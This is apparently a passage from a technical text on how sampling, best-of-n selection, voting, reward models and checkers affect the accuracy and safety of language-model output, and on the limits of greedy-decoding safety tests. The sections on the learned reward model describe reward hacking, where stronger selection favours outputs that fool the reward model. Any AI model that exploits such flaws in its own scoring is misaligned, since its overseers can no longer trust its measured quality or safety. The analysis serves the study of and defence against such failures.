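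Rephrasing the question can reveal more. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, took wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B and repeated the questions with different wordings, instructions and decoding settings. At least one variation produced the right answer for 62% of them. Another 36% stayed wrong in every variation, and in the remaining 2% the model expressed uncertainty at some point. About ten rewordings were enough for a fairly stable result. (Kim and colleagues call the persistent errors "confabulations", while Farquhar and colleagues use that word for answers that change arbitrarily.)

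Rephrasing a question can correct a model's error, but the model may still get most of the reworded versions wrong. For the typical question of this kind, only 17% of Gemma's answers to the reworded versions were right, and 13% of Llama's. A user who didn't already know the true answer would have had no reason to choose it over the more frequent wrong ones.

Many of the persistent errors were probably guesses that the model stated as facts. When Kim and colleagues told the model it could say "I don't know", the share of persistent errors fell from 36% to 4%, and the share expressing some uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed half of the remaining persistent errors.

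Changing the decoding method did little to correct these errors either. In tests by Kim and colleagues, ActLCD and another method that uses a model's internal signals corrected almost none of the persistent errors they detected. Methods that used outside information corrected about 20%.

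## Generating several answers and choosing one

Best-of-n draws n completions of a prompt and shows the one with the highest score, so its effect on safety depends on how the score ranks safe and unsafe completions. Suppose 40% of a prompt's completions are unsafe and four are drawn. If the score always ranks safe completions above unsafe ones, the user sees an unsafe one only when all four are unsafe, which happens 0.4⁴ = 2.6% of the time. If the score is unrelated to safety, the unsafe rate stays at 40%. If the score always ranks unsafe completions higher, the user sees an unsafe one whenever at least one of the four is unsafe, which happens 1 − 0.6⁴ = 87% of the time.

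The scores used in practice fall between these extremes. Most systems score completions by the model's own probability, agreement among the completions, a learned reward model or an external checker.

### The model's own probability

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on correct Python functions. They generated 100 programs for each HumanEval problem and picked the one with the highest average log-probability per token. The chosen program passed the unit tests on 44.5% of the problems, compared with 37.7% when only one program was generated. At least one of the 100 programs passed on 77.5% of the problems, so they often picked a program that failed when another would have passed.

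Ranking by sequence probability instead could do slightly worse than picking at random, perhaps because it favours short programs. The result for the average is good evidence that probability can help find working code, but it is little evidence about security, where Copilot's similar ranking made almost no difference.

The average has its own weakness. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, found that it tends to favour responses that never reach an answer, often because they repeat themselves or stop early. Their alternative, self-certainty, takes into account every token the model could have written. For a completion of m tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, it is

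self-certainty = −(1 / (m × V)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ log(V × pᵢ(j))

where pᵢ(j) is the probability of token j at position i. The score is 0 if the model considers all tokens equally likely at every position, and it grows as the probabilities become more concentrated. Which token the completion actually uses at a position doesn't affect the score there. An unlikely choice lowers the score only if it leaves the model less certain about what follows.

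With 64 samples from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH benchmark, choosing by self-certainty gave 56.7% accuracy, against 48.0% for greedy decoding. A plain majority vote reached 63.4%, and giving more votes to the more certain samples raised that only to 64.1%. Self-certainty is more useful for tasks such as programming, where there may be no majority answer because every completion may be different.

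Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, use confidence to decide which samples may vote. One version of their method, DeepConf, measures how concentrated the probabilities are over the last 2,048 tokens of each response. It keeps the most confident 10% of responses and takes a weighted vote among them. These are some of the accuracies with 512 samples per problem (HMMT, like AIME, is a mathematics competition):

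| Model and test | One sample | Majority vote | DeepConf |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1% | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 51.9% | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

HMMT has only 30 problems, so the drop in the last row amounts to about one problem. Fu, Wang and colleagues attribute such drops to confident but wrong responses, which they call a key limitation. The gain is also smaller on other tasks. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), a study of models that operate websites, DeepConf raised the success rate on one benchmark from 43.2% to 43.8%.

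Confidence may reflect how fluent a response is more than whether its reasoning holds. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, recalculated three confidence scores after shuffling the reasoning steps or hiding earlier steps from the model. On average, choosing answers by these scores still gave correct answers almost as often as before, although a shuffled argument no longer makes sense.

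The link between confidence and correctness can even reverse. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) found that Qwen3-8B's answers with higher log-probability were more likely to be correct when its reasoning mode was off, but less likely when it was on. Althoubi also tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence on eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations reliably beat a plain majority vote.

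These experiments measured correctness, not safety. If the program without a security check is more fluent, choosing by confidence score will tend to select it.

### Agreement among the samples

Majority voting works when the right answer is the most common one, even if it makes up less than half of the samples. If a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, with the rest scattered, a vote among 64 samples is right about 83% of the time. If the two percentages are swapped, the vote is right only about 17% of the time, compared with 30% for a single sample.

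Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, counted how often each case occurs on GPQA Diamond. Voting among 64 samples instead of taking one lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because gains were rarer but sometimes very large. The count includes questions on which the vote did only slightly worse. Both models are small and do badly on this test, so voting should do less damage with a stronger model.

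High agreement among samples was not a reliable sign of a right answer either. On the questions where Qwen's samples agreed most, the majority answer was right 52.5% of the time. Llama's was right 28.6% of the time, less often than on the questions where its samples agreed least.

Reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more likely to match. Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same question are identical. For Qwen3-8B on MATH500, it was 38% with reasoning off and 51% with reasoning on, and it rose in all ten such comparisons. That should make voting less useful, but reasoning also made the models wrong less often. The share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell by a factor of 2.7, which roughly offset the effect of more matching wrong answers.

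On factual questions, majority voting can't select a right answer that the model seldom gives. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that Qwen3-14B gave the right answer at least once in 32 samples for 24.6% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, but the majority answer was right for only 7.7%.

A majority vote across different models can be less accurate than the best single model, partly because models often make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of them and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Giving weak models as many votes as strong ones probably also lowered the vote's accuracy.

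*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for how much such correlation costs. If each of N voters is right with probability p, and the average correlation between any two is ρ, the share of right votes has the variance

p(1 − p) / N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Without correlation, the variance shrinks towards zero as N grows. With a correlation of 0.3, 15 voters give a result about as steady as three independent voters would, and adding more voters can't make it steadier than the equivalent of 3.3 independent voters.

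Minimum Bayes risk decoding extends voting to text in which no two completions match exactly. Translation researchers have long used it as an alternative to searching for the mode. It compares every completion with all the others and shows the one with the highest average similarity:

score(y) = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ similarity(y, y′)

where the sum runs over the other n − 1 completions y′. If the similarity is 1 for identical answers and 0 for all others, the method is a majority vote. With a softer measure, such as the number of shared phrases, it picks a typical completion.

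The most typical completion can come from a minority of the samples. Suppose four of ten replies to a harmful request are nearly identical refusals, and the other six comply in different ways. Let the similarity be 1 between two refusals, 0.3 between two harmful answers and 0 between a refusal and a harmful answer. Each reply's score is its average similarity to the other nine. Each refusal scores 3/9 = 0.33 and each harmful answer 1.5/9 = 0.17, so the method picks a refusal although most of the samples comply. If the similarity between harmful answers is 0.7 instead, they each score 0.39 and the method picks one of them.

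Choosing code by agreement can eliminate the safer program. If eight out of ten versions of the shopping-list program omit the check on the user's number, a vote on what the program should contain, or a search for the most typical version, would discard the two that include it.

### A learned reward model

A reward model is a separate model that predicts how highly people would rate a response. Developers usually train it on preference pairs like those used in DPO. Best-of-n then returns the response with the highest predicted reward.

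Any such choice can move the output only a limited distance from what the model would normally write. The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is the logarithm of the ratio of a completion's probability under best-of-n to its original probability, averaged over the completions that best-of-n produces.

To calculate it, replace each completion's score with its percentile u, the share of the model's completions that score lower. For a single draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the highest of n draws, its density is n × uⁿ⁻¹, which Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use in their analysis. The average of log u under this density is −1/n, so the divergence is

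log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

This is an upper bound when some completions have tied scores. In nats, the unit for natural logarithms, it equals 0.64 for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.24 for n = 512.

The bound is the same for every score, so it limits how far the output moves but not in which direction. Unsafe output can still become much more common within the bound. If 1% of a model's completions are unsafe and the reward model ranks all of them at the top, best-of-16 returns an unsafe one 15% of the time.

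Even a reward model that is right about 99% of completions can be dangerous at large n. Return to the prompt on which 40% of completions are unsafe. The reward model correctly ranks nearly all of these, 39% of the total, below every safe completion. The remaining 1% fool it, and it ranks them above everything else:

| Completions drawn | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe rate | 40% | 6% | 15% | 47% | 99% |

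The unsafe rate is lowest, at 5.8%, with five draws (n = 5). The first few draws help because the reward model filters out the unsafe completions it can detect. After that, each extra draw mainly adds another chance of including an unsafe completion that the reward model scores highly.

Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced the standard way to study it. One reward model stands in for human judgement, and other reward models are trained on its preferences. As selection by the trained models becomes stronger, the score from the original model first rises and then falls.

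Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward under best-of-n has at most one turning point as n increases. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. A developer with some trustworthy judgements of the same responses can therefore estimate where the peak is and stop there. The developer can also choose among the n responses at random, giving those with higher rewards a greater chance, so that a response isn't automatically chosen because of a single inflated score.

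In Yu, Wu and Block (2026), *From Curiosity to Caution*, the damage at large n is easy to see. They drew up to 512 answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and let a reward model choose. They then tried subtracting a penalty for unusual answers. To calculate it, they trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers, and used its prediction error as a sign that an answer was unlike them. These are the accuracies on three reasoning tests:

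| Test | Reward model, best n | Reward model, n = 512 | With penalty, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The reward model ranked a long, tidy, step-by-step solution to a laundry problem near the top, even though the solution halved the wrong quantity and arrived at 50 pounds instead of 100. The solution also failed to give its answer in the required format, which the penalty detected. Part of the penalty's benefit may therefore come from enforcing the format rather than from recognising sound reasoning.

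On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked best at n = 512. This gives some support to the popular expectation that more likely answers are safer, since staying close to the model's usual output avoided the reward model's mistakes. But typical answers are safer only if the model's usual output is safe. Yu and colleagues tested only whether answers were correct, though they expect their method to carry over to safety.

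Best-of-n is also open to reward hacking when it is judged by win rate, which comes from comparing responses in pairs, instead of by average reward. Sriraman and Block (2026) find this in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* and propose a variant that provably removes the problem.

Many reward models are meant to cover harmlessness as well as helpfulness, and a single number has to trade one against the other. In this invented example, each reply has a score out of ten for both:

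| Request and reply | Helpful | Harmless | Sum | Harmlessness counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, detailed answer | 9 | 2 | 11 | 13 |
| Harmful request, refusal | 1 | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| Innocent request that sounds dangerous, answer | 9 | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Innocent request that sounds dangerous, refusal | 1 | 9 | 10 | 19 |

When helpfulness and harmlessness have equal weight, best-of-n chooses the harmful answer. Doubling the weight on harmlessness prevents this, but the system then refuses the innocent request too. Requiring a harmlessness score of at least 3 and then choosing the most helpful reply handles both requests correctly. This minimum makes the harmlessness part of the reward model a pass/fail check.

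### An external checker

A good checker, such as a set of unit tests, can make the chosen answer much more likely to be correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues drew 1,000 programs from Codex for each problem in APPS, a collection of programming tasks that come with three worked examples each, and kept only the programs that reproduced all three examples. On the introductory problems, this raised the chance that a program was fully correct from 4.1% to 22.8%. At least one of the 1,000 programs was correct on 25.0% of these problems, so the three examples were usually enough to find a correct program when there was one.

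A system that checks many completions can also work best at a higher temperature than one that shows its first completion. For a small version of Codex, the best temperature was 0.2 when the researchers drew one program, but 0.8 when they drew 100 and counted a problem as solved if any of them passed the tests. At a low temperature, the 100 programs are so similar that choosing among them makes little difference.

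A checker catches only the faults it tests for. The shopping-list program would pass any test that enters a sensible number of items. A static analyser might flag the program's missing check, but it matches known patterns and can miss a new one. Toxicity classifiers miss some toxic text and also flag some harmless text. If one overrates the toxicity of text in African American English, generating new answers until one passes will remove harmless text in that dialect.

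Suppose 40% of completions are unsafe, and a checker flags 80% of the unsafe ones and 10% of the safe ones. Out of 100 completions, 8 unsafe and 54 safe ones pass, so 8/62 = 12.9% of those that pass are unsafe. If the system draws up to four completions and shows the first that passes, 12.9% of the completions it shows are still unsafe. The extra draws only reduce the chance of having nothing to show, from 38% to 0.38⁴ = 2%.

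When the checker rejects all four completions, the system should return an error or a fixed refusal. Because 84% of the completions it rejects are unsafe, showing the best of them would undo much of the benefit.

Lowering the 12.9% takes a safer model or a better checker. Each row of this table changes one thing in the example:

| Change | Unsafe among those that pass | Nothing passes in four draws |
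|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | 2.1% |
| Checker never flags safe completions | 11.8% | 1.0% |
| Only 20% of completions are unsafe | 5.3% | 0.3% |
| Checker flags 95% of unsafe completions | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Second checker, independent errors | 3.2% | 6.2% |
| Second checker, misses the same unsafe completions | 14.1% | 3.5% |

In the last two rows, a completion has to pass two equally accurate checkers. If their errors are independent, the second catches 80% of the unsafe completions that the first missed. If the second misses exactly the same ones, it catches nothing new but still rejects some safe completions, so the unsafe share among those that pass goes up. Two analysers that search for the same patterns may behave much like this second case, and so may two language models. Models that were wrong about Colombian law mostly chose the same wrong option, which is a reason not to rely on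 one model to check another.

The checker's misses can also be correlated across draws. On some prompts, all the unsafe completions may share a flaw that the checker can't detect. The checker then passes all of them while rejecting 10% of the safe ones, so 43% of what passes is unsafe, slightly more than with no checker. Drawing again doesn't help, because the next completion with the flaw will pass too.

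The unsafe share stays at 12.9% only if every prompt has the same unsafe rate. If half of the prompts have an unsafe rate of 80% and the other half have none, the average is still 40%, and 12.9% of the completions shown are unsafe with one draw. That share rises to 21% with up to four draws and 24% with no limit. The extra draws mostly go to the dangerous prompts, where the first completion usually fails and nearly half of the completions that eventually pass are unsafe. Limiting the number of draws therefore has some value as a safety measure.

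Picking the completion with the lowest toxicity score out of hundreds favours those whose toxicity the classifier underestimates, and picking by reward model score has the same problem. Showing the first completion that scores below a fixed threshold avoids this, because drawing more completions for a given prompt doesn't change the mix that passes.

A checker can't select a safe completion if the model didn't generate one, as in the Copilot scenario where every option was vulnerable. The system then has to change what the model generates, for example through constrained decoding or further training.

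## What a test at one decoding setting misses

Many safety tests run each prompt once or a few times with greedy decoding, although the finished product uses sampling. A prompt passes if its greedy completion is safe. But the test doesn't measure how much probability the model gives to unsafe completions of the same prompt, and some of those will eventually appear under sampling.

The formula used earlier for memorised passages shows how soon. If each draw is unsafe with probability p, the chance of at least one unsafe completion in k independent draws is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ:

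| Unsafe rate per draw | 10 draws | 100 draws | 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The same formula also gives the number of safe draws needed to rule out a given unsafe rate. Ten safe draws in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an unsafe rate of up to 26%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 safe draws from the same prompt. Repeating a greedy test 300 times doesn't provide the same evidence, because it produces nearly the same completion each time.

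### When the draws are not independent

Draws are independent if each one starts a new conversation with the same model, the same settings and new random numbers. Asking again within one conversation breaks this condition, because the model's input then includes its first reply. A service that reuses stored replies also breaks it, because many users see the same draw.

The formula can also give the wrong answer when p is an average over prompts. Suppose one prompt in 100 always produces an unsafe completion and the other 99 never do, so the average unsafe rate is 1%. Someone who picks a prompt at random and repeats it 100 times has a 1% chance of seeing an unsafe completion. If 100 people each pick a prompt at random, the chance that at least one of them sees an unsafe completion is 63%. Using the average rate in the formula therefore works for a stream of randomly chosen prompts but overstates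 the risk of repeating one prompt.

### Testing each prompt many times

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, borrows a method from engineers who run a product under stress until it fails. The method, APST, draws many responses to each prompt and estimates a failure rate. Broadwater used 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark based on regulations and company policies, and drew 100 responses per prompt at T = 0, 50 at T = 0.5 and 20 at T = 0.8. GPT-4o-mini labelled the responses. A response counted as a failure if it was harmful, incoherent, or failed to refuse a harmful request explicitly. These are the results for two of the four models at T = 0:

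| | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score, three responses per prompt | 0.978 | 0.989 |
| Failure rate, 100 responses per prompt | 19.5% | 7.8% |
| of which harmful | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| of which no explicit refusal | 14.1% | 0.5% |
| of which incoherent | 0.0% | 6.1% |

Broadwater concludes that models with similar benchmark scores can differ 2.5-fold in failure rate. But the benchmark deducts half a point for a missing refusal, while the failure rate counts it as a full failure. Applying the benchmark's scoring to the 100 responses gives about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS, still well below the scores from three responses. Drawing more responses makes an average steadier but doesn't systematically lower it, so the number of draws can't explain the rest of the gap.

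The gap between the models depends on what counts as a failure. Gemma's failure rate is about four times GPT-OSS's if only harmful responses count, 11 times if missing refusals also count, and 2.5 times if incoherent text counts as well.

Repeated draws show how failures are distributed over prompts. In a second paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), Broadwater reports that four models failed 14.4% of the time on average when each answered every prompt three times at T = 0. If all prompts had been equally risky, about 63% of the combinations of model and prompt would have had no failures. The actual share was 81.7%, so failures were concentrated in a minority of prompts. Estimates for most prompts settled after 20 to 50 responses.

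Broadwater estimates how many failures a deployed system will produce by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries. For 100,000 queries like those in the test, this gives about 19,500 failures for Gemma and 7,800 for GPT-OSS. Broadwater lists independence as an assumption, but the expected number doesn't depend on it. If failures cluster, the average stays the same, but a day without failures becomes more likely.

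Temperature made little difference to the failure rate of three models, but GPT-OSS-20B's rate fell from about 8% at T = 0 to 3% at T = 0.8. Since harmful responses and missing refusals made up only 1.7 percentage points at T = 0, most of the fall must come from fewer incoherent responses. For this model, a test at T = 0 overstates how often it would fail when sampling.

### Putting bounds on the unsafe rate

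Repeated sampling often returns completions that the tester has already seen. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, avoid this by searching the model's possible outputs in order of probability. Their program, BEAVER, builds a tree of partial outputs:

1. It starts with an empty output, which has probability 1.
2. It selects the most probable branch that it hasn't yet settled.
3. If the text on that branch is incomplete, it runs the model once to get the probability of each possible next token, and adds a new branch for each.
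4. If the text is a complete response, a checker labels it safe or unsafe.
5. It returns to step 2 until every unsettled branch is below a chosen probability, or until it has used up its budget of model runs.

At any point in the search, the total probability of the responses labelled safe is a lower bound on the probability of a safe response. Subtracting the total probability of those labelled unsafe from 1 gives an upper bound. The gap between the bounds is the total probability of the responses still unsettled. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other search that expands one branch at a time can settle all branches above the chosen probability in fewer model runs.

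In BEAVER's small example, a user asks for a command that lists files, and the checker rejects any command that deletes them. After eight model runs, BEAVER has found three safe commands with probabilities of 0.30, 0.18 and 0.10, and one unsafe command with a probability of 0.09. The probability of a safe response is therefore between 0.58 and 0.91.

BEAVER classifies a prompt as risky if the upper bound is below 90%, which means the model violates the safety property more than 10% of the time. It classifies a prompt as safe if the lower bound is at least 90%. If 90% falls between the two bounds, as in the example, the prompt is open, and further search may show that it is risky or safe.

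Wadhwa and colleagues used BEAVER to compare decoding settings for Qwen3-4B, with 300 prompts per task. The prompts combined a request with instructions that pushed the model towards an unsafe response. In the coding task, the model continued C or C++ programs that stopped just before an insecure line. In the toxicity task, it continued the openings of toxic sentences. Responses were at most 32 tokens long.

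| Decoding | Code: risky | Code: safe | Code: open | Toxicity: risky | Toxicity: safe | Toxicity: open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 103 | 53 | 144 | 52 | 144 | 104 |
| T = 0.75 | 102 | 100 | 98 | 45 | 170 | 85 |
| T = 0.5 | 98 | 148 | 54 | 44 | 203 | 53 |
| T = 0.7, top-p 0.8, top-k 20 | 102 | 189 | 9 | 45 | 234 | 21 |
| Greedy | 85 | 215 | 0 | 31 | 269 | 0 |

Greedy decoding leaves no prompt open because each prompt has only one output to check, so the 85 risky code prompts are 85 insecure outputs out of 300. At T = 1, a risky prompt may produce insecure code anywhere from just over 10% of the time to every time. The count of 103 risky code prompts at T = 1 is also a minimum. The true number could be as high as 247, but it is probably much closer to 103, because 40 of the 44 open code prompts settled in a longer search were safe and only four were risky.

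The totals also reveal what happened to the prompts in each category. For code, 163 prompts changed category between T = 1 and greedy decoding. These include all 144 open ones, so 19 prompts must have moved between risky and safe. The number of risky prompts fell by 18, which is only possible if all 19 went from risky to safe and one open prompt became risky. The same reasoning works for toxicity, where 126 prompts changed category:

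| Category at T = 1 | Secure code under greedy | Insecure code under greedy | Non-toxic text under greedy | Toxic text under greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 19 | 84 | 22 | 30 |
| Open | 143 | 1 | 103 | 1 |
| Safe | 53 | 0 | 144 | 0 |

A greedy test would have passed 215 code prompts, including 19 that produce insecure code more than 10% of the time at T = 1. It would also have passed 22 prompts that produce toxic text more than 10% of the time at T = 1. These counts could be off by a few, since repeating the T = 1 test changed the category of three to six prompts.

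Sharper decoding reduced the number of risky prompts in both tasks, and it probably reduced the average unsafe rate too. For toxicity, the bounds put the average at T = 1 between 9% and 32%, against 10% under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding has the lower average if more than about a twentieth of the unsettled probability belongs to toxic text, which seems likely. For code, the bounds put the average at T = 1 between 31% and 52% on the first 50 prompts, against 28% under greedy decoding on all 300.

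Still, greedy decoding produced insecure code for more than a quarter of the prompts. Some of those prompts would have produced secure code most of the time under sampling, like the prompt in the earlier two-prompt example whose most likely completion was unsafe. The improvement also depended on using fully greedy decoding, at least for code. At T = 0.7 with truncation, a much more common kind of setting, 102 code prompts were still risky.

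These results come from one small model and from prompts chosen to cause trouble. Sharpening would probably help less, or even do harm, with Gemma 3 12B, which gave toxic continuations at least 68% of the probability on average in the same toxicity task at T = 1. BEAVER needs access to the model's token probabilities, the computation it requires grows quickly with the length of the response, and its bounds are only as reliable as the checker.

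### Forecasting rare failures

A company can't run billions of test queries before releasing a model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a much smaller test to estimate what a model will produce in a large deployment. For each query, the researchers measure the probability of an unwanted output instead of recording a pass or a fail. Two queries that both pass a greedy test may have very different probabilities, such as one in a thousand and one in a billion.

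If query i has probability pᵢ of producing the unwanted output, the chance of seeing that output at least once in n queries is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Suppose each query has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a particular failure. A test with 1,000 queries has a 1% chance of finding the failure, while a deployment with 100,000 queries has a 63% chance of producing it. Jones and colleagues found that the total risk across queries can be high even when no single query is very likely to produce a failure.

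The probabilities vary widely across queries, and the most dangerous queries often account for much of the risk. Jones and colleagues forecast how dangerous the worst query will be as the number of queries grows. They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores in the test. They fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher, and extend the line to rarer queries.

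Suppose the worst of 100 queries typically has a probability of 1 in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has 1 in 10,000. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in queries, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or about 1 in 60.

To test their forecasts, the researchers used a model to write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then calculated the probability that several Claude models would answer with one particular harmful sentence. Forecasts for 90,000 queries based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. Across all sizes, the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error, in 34% of cases. A simpler method that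 fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low in 72% of cases.

The probability of one exact sentence understates the danger, because a model can give the same information in many wordings. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would produce the term more than half the time.

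The forecasts assume that the queries in deployment resemble those in the test, which may not hold if users change their requests after a refusal. They also rest on only ten points, and the experiments covered deployments at most 1,000 times the size of the test. For the sampled answers, a developer who changes the temperature would have to measure the probabilities again, because the new setting may change which queries are most dangerous.

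### Different outputs at temperature 0

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab (2025) sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different completions. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. The next tokens gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" in 992 completions and "New York City" in the other eight.

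The differences come from rounding. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which it adds numbers. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different token probabilities when the server is busy. If the two most likely tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one greedy decoding picks, and the rest of the text may then diverge. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) identifies varying batch sizes as the largest cause of such differences between runs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism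 in LLM Inference* (2025) finds that the number and version of the processors also matter. It also reports that reasoning models are especially sensitive, because a small early difference can change the rest of a long chain of reasoning.

If a safe and an unsafe continuation are nearly tied, a prompt can pass a safety test at temperature 0 on a quiet server and fail it on a busy one, because server load can affect rounding. Rounding can swap two tokens with probabilities of 0.451 and 0.449, but it won't normally lift a token from 0.01 to first place. Most rare unsafe completions will therefore stay hidden however often the tester repeats the test at temperature 0, so 1,000 such runs can't replace 1,000 samples at a nonzero temperature.

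Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 completions were then identical. The change made the server slower. Generating 1,000 short texts with a smaller model took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after one improvement.

### The dispute over determinism

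Thinking Machines Lab argues that developers should treat such variation as a bug to fix, since science depends on reproducible results. The changes between identical BEAVER runs, which Wadhwa and colleagues attribute to small variations in the probabilities the server returned, support this argument. If repeating the old test would have changed the results for three prompts, a developer who sees three more risky prompts after an update can't tell whether the update caused them.

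In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that a language model is a probability distribution over responses, and that reducing it to one response per prompt hides both what it can do and how it can fail. If the greedy response is safe, a greedy test records no risk for that prompt, even if 1% of sampled responses are harmful. A user who draws 16 responses then has about a 15% chance of getting at least one harmful response. Joshi and colleagues call this apparent safety an "illusion of robustness". They accept deterministic inference for debugging, checking that an update hasn't broken anything, and some kinds of training, but not as the standard for evaluation and deployment.

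Their criticism of greedy tests is sound, since 19 code prompts and 22 toxicity prompts pass such a test but are risky at T = 1. However, their measure of the illusion, like the toxicity measures discussed earlier, gives sampling more chances to fail than greedy decoding. They take the share of prompts with at least one harmful response in k samples, subtract the share with a harmful greedy response, and divide the result by the first share. If greedy decoding is harmful on 10% of prompts, and sampling is harmful 10% of the time on every prompt, then with 16 samples 88% of the risk counts as hidden.

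Some of their evidence for the benefits of sampling has a similar weakness. In their tests of language understanding, they compare a majority vote among ten sampled answers with a single greedy answer. Any advantage for the vote may come from combining ten answers, so it doesn't show that a single sampled answer is better than the greedy one.

A more basic problem with Joshi and colleagues' argument is that it is mostly about greedy decoding, whereas Thinking Machines Lab's remedy concerns arithmetic. A server with reproducible arithmetic can still sample, and if it records the seed, the number that starts its random number generator, it can reproduce any sampled response exactly. A tester can draw 300 responses with 300 different seeds, measure the unsafe rate, and later replay each failure. Reproducible arithmetic also makes it easier to keep the frequencies of different responses stable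 across runs and hardware, which Joshi and colleagues want.

Replaying a failure with its old seed is less informative after the developer changes the model. With the new probabilities, the same random numbers can produce a safe response even if the rate of unsafe responses hasn't changed, so the developer has to draw new samples to find out whether the fix worked.

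## Choosing default settings for deployment

A company that works out the safest temperature for its product may not be able to use it, because several developers no longer let customers set the temperature. The table below covers the models in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* (both as of 25 November 2026) and in Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* (as of October 2026). It also covers two newer models for which Google withdrew the setting, on 21 July 2026 according to Tech Dev Notes (2026). The last three rows give recommendations from Qwen, DeepSeek (*The Temperature Parameter*) and Mistral AI, which all still let customers choose.

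| Models | Can customers change the temperature? | Developer's advice | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | Remove the setting | None |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | Remove the setting if reasoning is on | None |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 | No | Leave the setting out | None |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | No | Remove the setting | None |
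| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | Keep the default of 1.0 | Lower values can cause loops and worse reasoning |
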